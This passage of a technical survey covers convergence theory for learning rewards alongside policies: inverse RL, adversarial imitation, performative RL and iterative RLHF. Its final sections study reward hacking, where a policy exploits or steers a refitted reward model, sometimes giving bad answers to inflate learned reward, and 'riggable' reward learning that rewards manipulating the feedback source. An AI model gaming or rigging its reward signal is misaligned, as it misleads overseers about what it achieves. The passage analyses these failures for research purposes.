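At θ = π, p has a local maximum of 5/12, although it reaches ¾ at θ = 0. Gradient ascent that starts near π converges to 5/12. A KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy doesn't help, because raising p from 5/12 to ½ would increase the reward and reduce the penalty, but small changes in θ can only lower p. θ = π therefore remains a local maximum of the penalised objective at every temperature.

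Neural networks can have the same problem. In a network with at least two hidden layers, *tanh* activations and no bias terms, setting all the hidden weights to zero makes the output zero for every input. If the network's output adjusts a reference policy, the policy equals the reference policy at this point, and the policy gradient is zero for every reward. The PL condition therefore fails on any parameter region that contains this point, unless the reference policy is optimal.

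These examples show that the PL condition doesn't follow from smoothness, positive probabilities, an exact critic or a KL penalty. It has to be proved for the policy class and parameter region in question. The examples don't contradict theorems that assume the condition, such as the 2025 result of Gaur and colleagues, but without such a proof the ε⁻³ rate is conditional on that assumption.

With a separate parameter for each state and action, an entropy penalty does give a PL condition if every action's probability stays above some minimum. According to Zeng and colleagues, the PL constant shrinks with τ and with the square of that minimum. In the two-answer problem with g = 1 and τ = 0.1, the best policy gives b with probability 0.000045, whose square is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the rate in ε does not show this factor.

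Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the Hessian's eigenvalues stay away from zero, which can be hard to satisfy even in simple problems. For a two-answer softmax policy without a penalty, the second derivative of the return is g · p(1−p)(1−2p), where p is the probability of the first answer and g is its reward minus the other's. This derivative is zero when p = 1/2, which is a natural starting point for the policy.

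Zeng and colleagues require an invertible Hessian at every parameter setting. Their softmax policy can't satisfy this. Adding the same number to all the parameters in one state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue. Fixing one parameter per state removes this redundancy, but in the two-answer problem at g = τ = 1, the second derivative is still zero for the policy that gives answer a 26% of the time. The formula for dθ*/dx needs an invertible Hessian only at the best policy, where the second derivative is about −0.2, so a weaker assumption may be enough.

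### Differentiating the training run instead

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, assume neither the PL condition nor a unique optimal policy. They define the upper objective using the policy that a particular randomised training algorithm returns, whether or not that policy is optimal. Their setting also includes constraints, such as a limit on unsafe behaviour.

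To differentiate this objective, they replace every reward used in training with a coin toss that has the same mean. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 otherwise. The tosses and the other random choices fully determine the returned policy, so the reward parameters affect it only through the toss probabilities. The identity behind the policy gradient then gives an unbiased estimate of the total gradient without differentiating the training updates.

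This generality requires many samples, about ε⁻⁸ when the policy and the upper objective both have accuracy ε, or 10¹⁶ at ε = 0.01. The objective also depends on the training algorithm, so changing the step size or run length changes the problem being solved.

### Claims of global convergence

In this literature, "global" often describes only the policy's response. Gaur and colleagues (2026) prove that if the PL condition holds on a larger region of policies, the response their algorithm tracks is the best policy in that region, but the reward still only approaches a stationary point of Φ.

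In the two-answer problem, for example, the policy response is globally optimal for every g, but Φ has a second stationary point at g ≈ 3.4 when τ = 1. From any larger gap, gradient descent increases g without limit, and Φ approaches log 2 ≈ 0.693, above its minimum of 0.647. The policy still gives answer a almost every time, so it collects more true reward than the policy at the minimum of Φ.

A proof that online preference learning with neural networks finds a low-regret policy would have to show that the policy reaches a global optimum for each reward, that the reward reaches a global optimum of its own objective, and that this optimum leads to low regret under r*. No result in the rate table shows all three. The online RLHF results by Wu and colleagues bound regret under r*, but they assume an exact maximum-likelihood fit and the exact closed-form policy, which gradient training of a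 neural network does not guarantee.

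## Learning the reward from demonstrations during training

Demonstrations record what an expert did, so they don't change when the policy does. This removes one difficulty of the two-level problem, that the policy could lower the comparison loss by generating pairs that were easier to predict. Two families of algorithms learn a reward from demonstrations while training a policy on it. Maximum-likelihood methods fit a reward that makes the expert's actions probable. Adversarial methods search for the reward under which the expert outperforms the learner by the most, and train the learner to close that gap.

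### Maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions

The 2022 algorithm by Zeng and colleagues belongs to the first family. Its objective for the reward parameters w is

L(w) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_w(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π_w is the policy that maximises the reward r_w plus an entropy bonus, at a temperature of 1. The reward affects the likelihood only through this policy, but the gradient is still simple. The closed form gives log π_w as Q − V, and the derivatives of Q and V cancel along a trajectory much as potentials do in reward shaping. What remains is

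∇L(w) = E_expert[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_w(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π_w[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_w(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A gradient step therefore raises the reward for the expert's behavior and lowers it for the policy's behavior. The step doesn't require computing a Hessian or dividing by a small penalty weight.

In the two-answer problem with a true gap of 1, an expert at temperature 1 gives answer a 73% of the time. If the learned gap is g, the derivative of the expected log-likelihood of the expert's answers is σ(1) − σ(g), which is zero only at g = 1, so the likelihood is highest at the true gap. But the comparison loss on the policy's own answers had its minimum at g = 0.80.

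Each iteration of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the current reward, including the entropy bonus.
2. Set the new policy proportional to exp(Q).
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
4. Move w by a step size α times the difference between their discounted sums of reward gradients.

The exact gradient needs trajectories from π_w, but step 3 draws them from a policy that has had only one update since the reward last changed. The proof controls the resulting bias with a tracking argument. Let eₖ be the largest error in the current policy's Q-values, compared with the optimal ones for the current reward, and let L_q be the most that the optimal Q-values can change per unit change in w. Then

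eₖ ≤ γ · eₖ₋₁ + 2L_q · ‖wₖ − wₖ₋₁‖

At γ = 0.99, the error settles at no more than 200 L_q times the size of a reward step. Small reward steps therefore keep the policy close to optimal but slow reward learning. With α proportional to K^(−σ) over K iterations, the bound on the average squared gradient is of order K^(−σ) + K^(−(1−σ)). The best choice is σ = 1/2, which makes both terms K^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching an average squared gradient of 0.01 then takes about 10,000 iterations.

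The theorem allows nonlinear rewards with bounded, smoothly varying gradients. It assumes the algorithm can sample from the distribution of the expert's behaviour, so it has no term for the error from having only a few demonstrations.

### What linear rewards add

If the reward is linear in known features, r_w = w · φ, the likelihood is concave. Zeng and colleagues prove that in this case maximising the likelihood is the dual of an older problem, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is to find the most random policy whose expected features match the expert's. The reward weights w are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints.

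The linear case also supplies a link to the true reward that the general theorem lacks. The gradient ∇L(w) is now the difference between the expert's expected features and those of π_w. If the true reward is also linear in these features, with weights w*, then

J(π_expert; r*) − J(π_w; r*) = w* · ∇L(w) ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖∇L(w)‖

With ‖w*‖ = 1, an average squared gradient of 0.01 means π_w falls short of the expert by at most 0.1 on average over the run. This holds even when the demonstrations do not determine w*. The argument fails for a neural reward model, because a zero gradient then means only that π_w matches the expert on the network's features at its current weights, and the true reward may depend on other features.

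In experiments on five simulated robots, Zeng and colleagues gave each method a single expert trajectory and replaced the exact policy update with a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The better of their two versions reached 84% to 101% of the expert's score and beat the strongest earlier method, f-IRL, by 1% to 9%.

They also tested whether a learned reward would still work in a changed environment. They learned a reward from demonstrations by a four-legged robot, then used it to train a robot with disabled legs. The second robot scored 188 when trained on a learned reward that depended only on the state, compared with 320 when trained on the true reward. It scored −1 when trained on the reward implied by IQ-Learn, which fits Q-values instead of a separate reward. This failure resembles the swapped-buttons example, in which a reward that fitted the demonstrations had the original transitions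 built into it.

### Recovering a reward from samples

Renard and colleagues point out that this algorithm cannot run as stated, because it needs exact Q-values and infinitely long trajectories. Their version uses a simulator and stops each trajectory at a random time, chosen so that the estimates of Q-values and expected features are unbiased. The reward is linear, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

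They state the problem as a game. The policy maximises its regularised value under the learned reward, while the reward minimises the expert's shortfall from that maximum. For any reward r with optimal policy π_r, the shortfall is

τ/(1−γ) · E_expert[ KL( π_expert(· | s) ‖ π_r(· | s) ) ]

Minimising this is the same as maximising the expert's likelihood, so the game is another form of the problem that Zeng and colleagues solve.

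After T iterations, the expected shortfall is of order 1/√T, plus any error from the limited reward class and from cutting the demonstrations short. A shortfall of ε therefore takes about ε⁻² samples. Bringing the policy for the recovered reward within ε of the expert's action probabilities in every state takes about ε⁻⁴ samples, because the KL divergence is roughly the square of the difference in probabilities. For ε = 0.1, these counts are 100 and 10,000, up to constants. The constants can be large, since every iteration estimates a Q-value for each state and action. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, each iteration needs at least 10,000 trajectories.

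The guarantee covers the average of all the reward functions learned during the run, not the last one. Averaging linear reward functions gives another linear reward function, but averaging the weights of neural networks does not average the functions they represent.

### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) fits one reward to both demonstrations and preference comparisons. It maximises a weighted sum of the demonstration likelihood and the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with the policy optimised for the reward under a KL penalty. The average squared gradient again converges at rate K^(−1/2), and the limit is a stationary point of the combined likelihood. The comparisons come from a fixed data set, so the policy cannot influence them.

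An example with two possible answers, a and b, shows how the joint method differs from the standard pipeline. Suppose the temperature is 1, the expert gave a in 730 of 1,000 demonstrations, and b happened to win three of four human comparisons between the answers. If the two data sets are weighted by size, the joint optimum pools the counts, so the policy gives a with probability 731/1,004, or 73%. The pipeline first imitates the demonstrations and then optimises a reward fitted only to the comparisons. This multiplies the odds of a over b from the two sources, 730/270 and 1/3, so the policy gives a only 47% of the time.

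With unlimited data, the joint method picks *a* 73% of the time and the pipeline picks it 88% of the time, because the pipeline applies the same preference twice. Applying it twice is not an error if the goal is to improve on the demonstrations, which is the purpose of the KL-regularised objective. But the two methods have different target policies, so one can score better without estimating the reward more accurately.

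Li and colleagues found that the joint method outperformed the pipeline on language models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although another reward model scored the outputs. On three simulated robots, they measured the true reward, using 10,000 demonstrations from good policies and 20,000 comparisons between poor and mediocre behaviour for training. The joint method started from a random policy and still beat the pipeline, which started from a policy trained to copy the demonstrations. The pipeline's reinforcement learning stage did not improve on that starting policy.

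### The adversarial game

The second family takes its form from generative adversarial networks, in which one network tries to distinguish real data from another network's output. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Leaving out the entropy bonus, its objective is

min over π, max over r: J(π_expert; r) − J(π; r) − ψ(r)

where ψ is a penalty on the reward. If the true reward belongs to the class and the worst-case gap is at most ε, the learner is within ε of the expert under r*, whether or not anyone can identify r*.

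Apart from the penalty, the reward gradient is again the difference between the expert's reward gradients and the learner's. In the likelihood method, however, an entropy bonus gives the policy a single optimum to move toward. Without either this bonus or a penalty on the reward, the policy and reward updates can keep reacting to each other without converging.

A problem with one prompt and two answers, a and b, reduces to the simplest such game. Let answer a earn reward y and answer b earn zero, and let x be the expert's probability of giving answer a minus the learner's probability of giving it. The gap between their expected rewards is then xy. Training adjusts the policy, which changes x, to minimise this gap and adjusts the reward y to maximise it. At the equilibrium, x = y = 0, so the learner matches the expert.

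With simultaneous gradient steps of size η, the updates are

x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 in 100 steps, as x and y spiral outwards around the equilibrium. Smaller steps don't fix this if we also run more of them. The table uses η = 1/√K for a run of K steps, a common choice in convergence theorems, and gives distances as multiples of the starting distance:

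| Steps K | Step size η | Distance of the last iterate | Distance of the average iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.65 | 0.009 |

The average of the iterates approaches the equilibrium, but the last iterate is farther from it than the starting point. Updating x first and then using its new value to update y stops the distance from growing, but x and y still circle the equilibrium forever.

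### How a penalty stops the cycling

Subtracting the strongly concave penalty (μ/2)y² from the gap changes the second update to

y ← y + η(x − μy)

With μ = 1 and η = 0.1, starting from x = 1 and y = 0 in rescaled units, the distance falls to 0.008 after 100 steps because the penalty pulls the reward back towards zero and damps the rotation. The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. With μ = 0.05 and the same η, the distance still grows.

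By symmetry, adding (μ/2)x² to the policy's objective has the same effect. Entropy regularisation has this effect in the likelihood methods, so they don't need a penalty on the reward.

A penalty can also move the equilibrium. If we replace (μ/2)y² with (μ/2)(y − 1)², the reward is still zero at equilibrium, but x becomes −μ. With μ = 0.1, a learner copying an expert who gives *a* 50% of the time would converge to giving it 60% of the time. A penalty centred on zero reward avoids this, because every policy, including the expert's, is optimal when all rewards are zero.

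### Solving for the reward before each policy step

In *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) prove global convergence with nonlinear rewards, provided the objective is strongly concave in the reward parameters for every policy. Their algorithm updates the reward many times for each policy update, so the reward stays close to its best response to the current policy.

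In the two-answer game with the first penalty, the best response is y = x/μ, so the policy minimizes x²/(2μ), which has a single minimum at x = 0. Without a penalty, and with y restricted to between −1 and 1, the best response jumps from 1 to −1 as x goes from positive to negative, whereas strong concavity in y keeps it continuous.

The paper describes linear rewards as a special case of its condition, but a linear reward has no curvature, so all the curvature must come from the penalty. With a nonlinear reward, the penalty may also have to cancel curvature in the wrong direction. If the reward's gradient changes by at most L_r per unit change in its parameters, a penalty with curvature above 2L_r/(1−γ), which is 200 L_r at γ = 0.99, is always enough.

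Strong concavity in the reward doesn't make the problem convex in the policy. Guan and colleagues therefore also prove that the worst-case objective, with the reward at its best response, has no bad stationary points when the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action. They give rates for several policy updates:

- Projected gradient, Frank–Wolfe and natural policy gradient methods need about ε⁻⁴ samples to come within ε of the best worst-case objective. For the natural gradient, there is also an error floor if the policy class is too limited.
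- Trust region policy optimisation needs about ε⁻³ samples.
- Adding an entropy bonus to the trust region method reduces this to about ε⁻², but changes the objective.

The number of reward steps per policy step grows only logarithmically with 1/ε, but it depends strongly on the discount factor. The bound on the error left after k reward steps is of order exp(−(1−γ)²k). At γ = 0.99, ignoring constants, reducing this bound a hundredfold takes about 46,000 reward steps.

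The theorems bound the worst-case objective averaged over all the policies in the run, so they apply to a policy chosen at random from the run. This objective includes the penalty. In the two-answer game, an objective of ε allows x to be as large as √(2με). With μ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a true reward of 1 for answer a, the learner can still fall short of the expert by 0.14. For a fixed quadratic penalty and linear rewards, halving the bound on the true loss requires dividing ε by four.

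### A guarantee for the last iterate

*On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) proves that the last policy and the last reward converge when each gets one gradient step per iteration. The setting is the linear–quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the costs are quadratic. The policy is also linear, and the algorithm learns the cost matrices.

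A bad policy can make such a system unstable. If s′ = 1.2s + a and the policy is a = −ks, the state shrinks only when k is between 0.2 and 2.2. Starting from s = 1, the squared states add up to 5.3 at k = 0.3, 50 at k = 0.21 and infinity at k = 0.2. A reward update could move the policy towards this boundary, so the proof must show that every policy in the run keeps the system stable.

The reward step must be small compared with the policy step, but the convergence proof also requires the policy step to be small compared with the reward step. A further condition on the range of allowed costs and the strength of the penalty ensures that some ratio of the two steps meets both requirements. Under these conditions, the squared gradient falls below ε within order 1/ε iterations. If the limiting cost matrices lie inside the allowed region and the equations for the optimal policy are well behaved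 there, the distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks by a constant factor at each iteration.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and a strongly convex penalty on the costs. Cai and colleagues show that the equilibrium policy is the expert's when there is no penalty, but the algorithm needs one to converge. With the penalty, the equilibrium policy matches the expert's only if the expert is also optimal for the costs that minimize the penalty. Zero costs are not allowed here, so the penalty cannot be centred on zero.

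### Neural networks and the average policy

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses two-layer networks for the policy, the reward and the critic. Each iteration takes one natural gradient step on the policy and one gradient step on the reward. After T iterations, the worst-case gap between expert and learner is of order 1/√T, plus a bias from the penalty and errors from sampling and the networks.

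The guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random and follows it for the whole episode, so the penalty does not have to be strongly convex and its weight can be zero. As in the two-answer game, the average can converge while the individual policies cycle.

How much this matters depends on the expert. If the expert is optimal under r*, no policy in the mixture can do better, so a small average gap means most of the policies are nearly as good as the expert. If the expert is suboptimal, policies that beat it can offset others that do much worse, and the last policy may be one of the worse ones.

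The network error vanishes only for very wide networks. The theorem requires a width of order T⁶ times the tenth power of the radius within which the weights may move to obtain the 1/√T rate. At T = 100, the first factor alone is about a trillion hidden units. Networks this wide behave almost like linear functions of their weights, which makes the reward player's problem nearly concave. The theorem also requires the transition probabilities to have a related linear structure and the learner's policies to cover the expert's behavior.

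### Faster rates from two penalties

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, penalise both the policy and the reward. The policy's penalty is τ times its KL divergence from a reference policy, and the reward's penalty is (α/2) times its average square over a mixture of the expert's and the learner's visits. With N expert trajectories and K episodes, the regularised gap is at most of order 1/K + 1/N for fixed τ and α, with high probability. Earlier adversarial methods for general function classes had bounds of order 1/√K + 1/√N. For an accuracy of 0.01, the new bound reduces the order of both K and N from 10,000 to 100.

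The KL penalty makes the policy's loss quadratic in its value errors, as it did for known and preference-based rewards. The curvature of the quadratic reward penalty controls errors from the reused demonstrations and the noisy learner trajectories. In each episode, the algorithm estimates Q-values optimistically, computes the policy in closed form, collects one trajectory and updates the reward.

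Part of the reward penalty depends on the learner's behavior, so the policy trains on r + ½α(1−ω)r² instead of r, where ω is the expert's share of the mixture. With α = 1 and ω = ½, a learned reward of 1 counts as 1.25 and a reward of −1 counts as −0.75.

The 1/K + 1/N rate applies to the regularised gap. With rewards between −1 and 1, the learner's shortfall in true reward can exceed that gap by up to αH/2 plus τ times the expert's KL divergence from the reference policy. With α = 0.1 and H = 10, the first term is 0.5. Reducing α and τ shrinks this excess but enlarges the constants in the bound, so the theorem does not show that 1/ε samples are enough to reduce the shortfall in true reward to ε.

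According to Zhou and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards reaches an excess KL risk of order 1/N from N demonstrated trajectories alone. The result holds even if the expert is stochastic and the reward class is misspecified. If the class is correctly specified and total reward lies between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of ε between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions limits the difference in their expected total reward to √(ε/2). The worst-case difference therefore falls only as 1/√N.

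The table shows where each method gets the curvature that the plain game lacks:

| Result | What converges | Which iterate | Source of curvature | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Squared gradient of the likelihood | Average over the run | Entropy bonus | K^(−1/2) |
| Li and colleagues | Squared gradient of the joint likelihood | Average over the run | KL penalty | K^(−1/2) |
| Renard and colleagues | Expert's shortfall under the learned reward | Average reward | Entropy bonus | ε⁻² samples |
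| Guan and colleagues | Worst-case gap minus the reward penalty | Average over the run | Reward penalty | ε⁻² to ε⁻⁴ samples |
| Cai and colleagues | Policy and cost parameters | Last | Reward penalty and quadratic costs | Eventually geometric |
| Zhang and colleagues | Worst-case gap | Mixture of policies | None needed | T^(−1/2), plus penalty bias and network error |
| Zhou and colleagues | Regularised gap | Mixture of policies | Both penalties | 1/K + 1/N |

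Learning a reward is not always necessary for a fast rate. Behaviour cloning fits the policy directly to the expert's actions and needs no interaction with the environment. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that it needs about 1/ε demonstrations when the expert is deterministic, rising to 1/ε² in the worst case when the expert acts randomly. But it can fail badly with very few demonstrations. In the single-trajectory experiments by Zeng and colleagues, cloning scored 78 on the humanoid robot, compared with 5,390 for the better version of their method.

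## When the policy influences the feedback

Some feedback depends on the policy, unlike an expert's demonstrations, so the policy can change the reward that training uses next. For example, a recommender system can change its users' tastes, and a reward model refitted to a policy's answers changes with those answers. An algorithm can ignore this influence or account for it, and either choice can go wrong.

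### Stable policies and optimal policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study environments whose rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. Write V(π; π′) for the value of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. They define two targets:

- A policy π is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces, so no other policy π′ has a higher V(π′; π).
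- A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π; π), its value after the environment has responded to it.

Repeated retraining aims at the first target. The learner deploys a policy, observes the changed environment, finds the best policy for that environment as if it were fixed, and deploys that policy. Iterative RLHF has the same form, because each refit changes the reward and the next round of policy training treats the new reward as fixed.

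A version with a single number θ as the policy shows how this can go. Each round maximises

θ(1 + sθ_old) − θ²/2

where s is the sensitivity of the reward to the previous policy and θ²/2 is a regularisation penalty. The best response is 1 + sθ_old, so each round multiplies the distance from the stable point, 1/(1 − s), by s. The best fixed choice instead maximises θ(1 + sθ) − θ²/2.

| Sensitivity s | Repeated retraining | Best fixed choice |
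|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Converges to 4/3, worth 0.889 | 2, worth 1 |
| 0.75 | Converges to 4, worth 8 | None, because the value grows without limit |
| 1.2 | Diverges | None, for the same reason |
| −1.2 | Diverges, overshooting further each round | 0.29, worth 0.147 |

At s = 0.25, retraining stops at 4/3 because no other θ does better while the reward stays fixed. A larger θ would also raise the next round's reward, but retraining does not account for this. The last row shows that retraining can diverge even when a best choice exists.

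A stronger penalty makes retraining converge. If the penalty is λθ²/2, the best response is (1 + sθ_old)/λ, and retraining converges whenever λ exceeds the absolute value of s. Mandal and colleagues prove a result of this kind for finitely many states and actions. They penalise ½λ times the sum of squared discounted visits to each state and action. Suppose that a unit change in these visits changes the rewards by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p. With S states, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for the regularised problem if

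λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1−γ)⁴

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The transition probabilities make the proof harder, because changing them also changes which visit frequencies are possible.

The penalty that guarantees convergence can be very strong. With 10 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, fixed transitions and ε_r = 0.01, the theorem requires λ above about 76,000. At that strength, rewards between 0 and 1 can change the vector of discounted visits, whose entries sum to 10, by at most 0.00006, so the policy converges but hardly responds to the reward. Retraining may converge with a much weaker penalty, since the theorem covers the worst case.

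Mandal and colleagues extend the result to single gradient steps and to finite samples. With finite samples, the learner's data about each new environment come only from the policy it has just deployed, so the theorem also requires a coverage assumption.

### Reaching the optimal policy

The scalar example suggests a way to reach the best fixed choice: deploy choices slightly above and below θ, let the reward respond to each, and move θ toward the one with the higher value. At θ = 4/3 and s = 0.25, deploying θ + 0.1 gives a value of 0.920, while deploying θ − 0.1 gives 0.853. The slope is (0.920 − 0.853)/0.2 ≈ 0.33, so θ should be increased.

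Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm. It perturbs the policy in random directions, evaluates each perturbed policy in the environment it produces, and estimates the full gradient from the differences. It then moves part of the way towards the policy that scores highest under this gradient, keeping every action's probability above a minimum.

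Chen and Huang prove that, with a strong enough entropy bonus, every stationary point is performatively optimal. Their algorithm then comes within ε of the best value after ε⁻⁴ policy evaluations, up to constant and logarithmic factors. They say that all earlier methods for this setting aimed for stable policies.

The theorem assumes that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough. It also requires a strong entropy bonus. For the same 10 states and two actions, with γ = 0.9, fixed transitions, and rewards that depend linearly on the policy with a sensitivity of 0.01, the temperature must be at least 566, even if every policy visits all states equally often. At that temperature, rewards between 0 and 1 leave the policy almost uniform. With a weaker bonus, the theorem still bounds the regret at a stationary point, but the bound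 includes a constant that more evaluations can't remove.

With a learned reward, each evaluation would require labelling answers from a slightly different policy and refitting the reward model. At ε = 0.1, ε⁻⁴ is 10,000 evaluations. The method would also maximise the refitted reward, which may differ from the true reward.

### The term that iterative training drops

Gauthier and colleagues treat iterative RLHF as a two-level problem with the policy above and the reward model below, the reverse of the formulation in *PARL*:

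maximise over θ: F(θ) = J(x*(θ), θ), where x*(θ) minimises L(x, θ)

Here θ are the policy parameters, x are the reward parameters, J is the KL-regularised objective under the learned reward, and L is the reward model's loss on the policy's answers. The chain rule gives

∇F(θ) = ∂J/∂θ + (dx*/dθ)ᵀ · ∂J/∂x

Standard training follows only the first term and drops the second, the steering term. Differentiating the optimality condition for x*, as A-PARL does for the best policy, gives

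dx*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂x∂θ, where H = ∂²L/∂x²

The policy affects L only by changing how often each answer appears. The steering term can therefore be written as an ordinary policy gradient with a bonus added to each answer's reward:

bonus(s, a) = −E_π[ ∇r̂ ] · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x and ℓ(s, a) is the loss on one answer. The bonus measures how much the learned reward of the policy's answers would rise, on average, if the reward model gave slightly more weight to this answer when refitting.

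Suppose answers a and b have true rewards of 1 and 0, but the reward model can only give both the same reward x. If the policy chooses a with probability p, a least-squares fit sets x = p. The ordinary policy gradient is zero because both answers have the same learned reward. The bonus is 1 − p for a and −p for b, so adding it to x recovers the true rewards of 1 and 0.

This works more generally when raters give scores. If the reward model has an adjustable constant and minimises squared error with no penalty on its parameters, its errors on the policy's answers average to zero. The average learned reward after refitting then equals the average true reward, so maximising F maximises the true regularised objective, even if the model is too simple to represent r*.

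Without an adjustable constant, the steering term can make the policy worse. Suppose answers a and b have true rewards of 1 and −5, and the model assigns them x and −x. If the policy gives a with probability p, the least-squares fit is x = 5 − 4p, and the average learned reward after refitting is (2p − 1)(5 − 4p). This is highest at p = 0.875, where it is 1.125 but the average true reward is only 0.25. Giving the bad answer 12.5% of the time widens the learned difference between the answers, raising the learned reward of a from 1 to 1.5. Ordinary retraining without a KL penalty converges to always giving a, for a true reward of 1.

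Comparisons don't determine the reward's additive constant, so the argument about average error doesn't apply to Bradley–Terry models. Gauthier and colleagues also derive the steering term for comparisons, but they don't prove that maximising F leads to low regret under r*.

### What is proved about alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term alignment collapse for a loop in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and refitting on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. The gradient formula holds under these assumptions:

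- The prompts and answers form a compact set, and the policy gives every answer a positive probability.
- The policy, the learned reward and the loss vary smoothly with their parameters.
- The reward loss is strongly convex in x, so there is one best fit that changes smoothly with the policy.
- The reward model refits completely after each change in the policy.

A separate proposition shows that ordinary training can converge to a suboptimal point. The policy chooses a vector y, and the true reward has a single peak. The reward model is linear with no constant term, r̂(y) = w · y, and the policy incurs a penalty proportional to the squared length of y. Each round, the policy picks the y that exactly maximizes r̂(y) minus the penalty, and the reward model takes one gradient step on the squared error at that y.

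The best response always points in the same direction as w, so the gradient step only lengthens or shortens w. If w starts in the wrong direction, training never corrects it. The policy also goes too far in the direction of w. With the constants from the paper's simulation, the true reward peaks at 10, at a distance of 3.46 from the origin. Even if w points at the peak, small reward steps lead the policy to a distance of about 4.99, where the true reward is only about 5.

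At that point, the learned reward is essentially correct for the policy's current choice but has the wrong slope, because it keeps rising with distance while the true reward falls. If the reward model refitted completely and the policy allowed for this, the policy would stop at 3.35, where the true reward is 9.96. The failure depends on learning from only one choice at a time with a very restricted model, so it doesn't show that larger reward models must behave this way.

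### Tests of a correction

To avoid inverting H, Gauthier and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. They also replace the average reward gradient with the gradient at the answer itself. For squared error, the bonus becomes

−( r̂(s, a) − r*(s, a) ) · ‖∇r̂(s, a)‖²

The simplified bonus always penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, but the exact bonus does not always do so. In the example with true rewards of 1 and −5, when the policy almost always gives a, the exact bonus for b is +4 and the simplified one is −4. The simplified bonus can therefore be safer than the exact bonus it approximates, but computing it requires the true reward.

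A second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed at its last update. If that update lowered an answer's predicted reward, the model had probably overrated the answer. This version needs no extra labels.

In a toy problem with 10-dimensional actions, the researchers trained a small neural reward model for 4,000 iterations. Ordinary training improved at first and then drifted away from the best action, while training with the simplified bonus came close to it. But the bonus used the true reward, and widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem without the bonus. Keeping all past data also let ordinary training approach the best action, but enlarging a buffer of recent data from 1 to 500 samples did not reliably help.

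In this experiment, the strong convexity assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints where the researchers computed H. Its smallest eigenvalue was always negative and fell as low as −10.2. The gradients from the simplified and inverse-Hessian corrections still pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 iterations. Each iteration chose the best of eight answers by learned reward, with or without the correction, and trained the policy to imitate it. A separate language model then compared the trained models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

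| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true preference labels, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Correction estimated from reward updates, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The first version had extra information when choosing answers, so its lead does not show how well correcting for influence would work without that information. The comparison in the second row is fairer, but the evidence is weak because the one-sided p-value is 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided) and all the models come from one random seed.

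The "true" preferences in training also came from a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B and favoured answers to which that model assigned high probability, whether or not they were truthful. The TruthfulQA results therefore don't directly show whether the correction increased the reward that training was meant to maximise.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The policy that gave a bad answer to raise its later reward had an incentive to manipulate the reward model. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define two properties that limit such incentives. They study an agent that knows how its behaviour will affect the reward function it learns, and that maximises whatever reward function it ends up with.

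A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward, so the agent's actions can only reveal it. A process is unriggable if, from any point on, the agent's actions do not change the expected reward function, and riggable otherwise.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its reward function. Being a banker is easier, so the banker reward pays 10 and the doctor reward pays 1. The same rule can have different properties depending on what the parents would say:

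| What the parents would say | Type of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | None, because both parents give the same answer |
| All four combinations, with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not its probability |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Riggable | Determines the reward |

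In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10. Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father, even though asking her is worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes this kind of sacrifice if the process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, an optimal agent always makes such a sacrifice under some relabelling of the reward functions.

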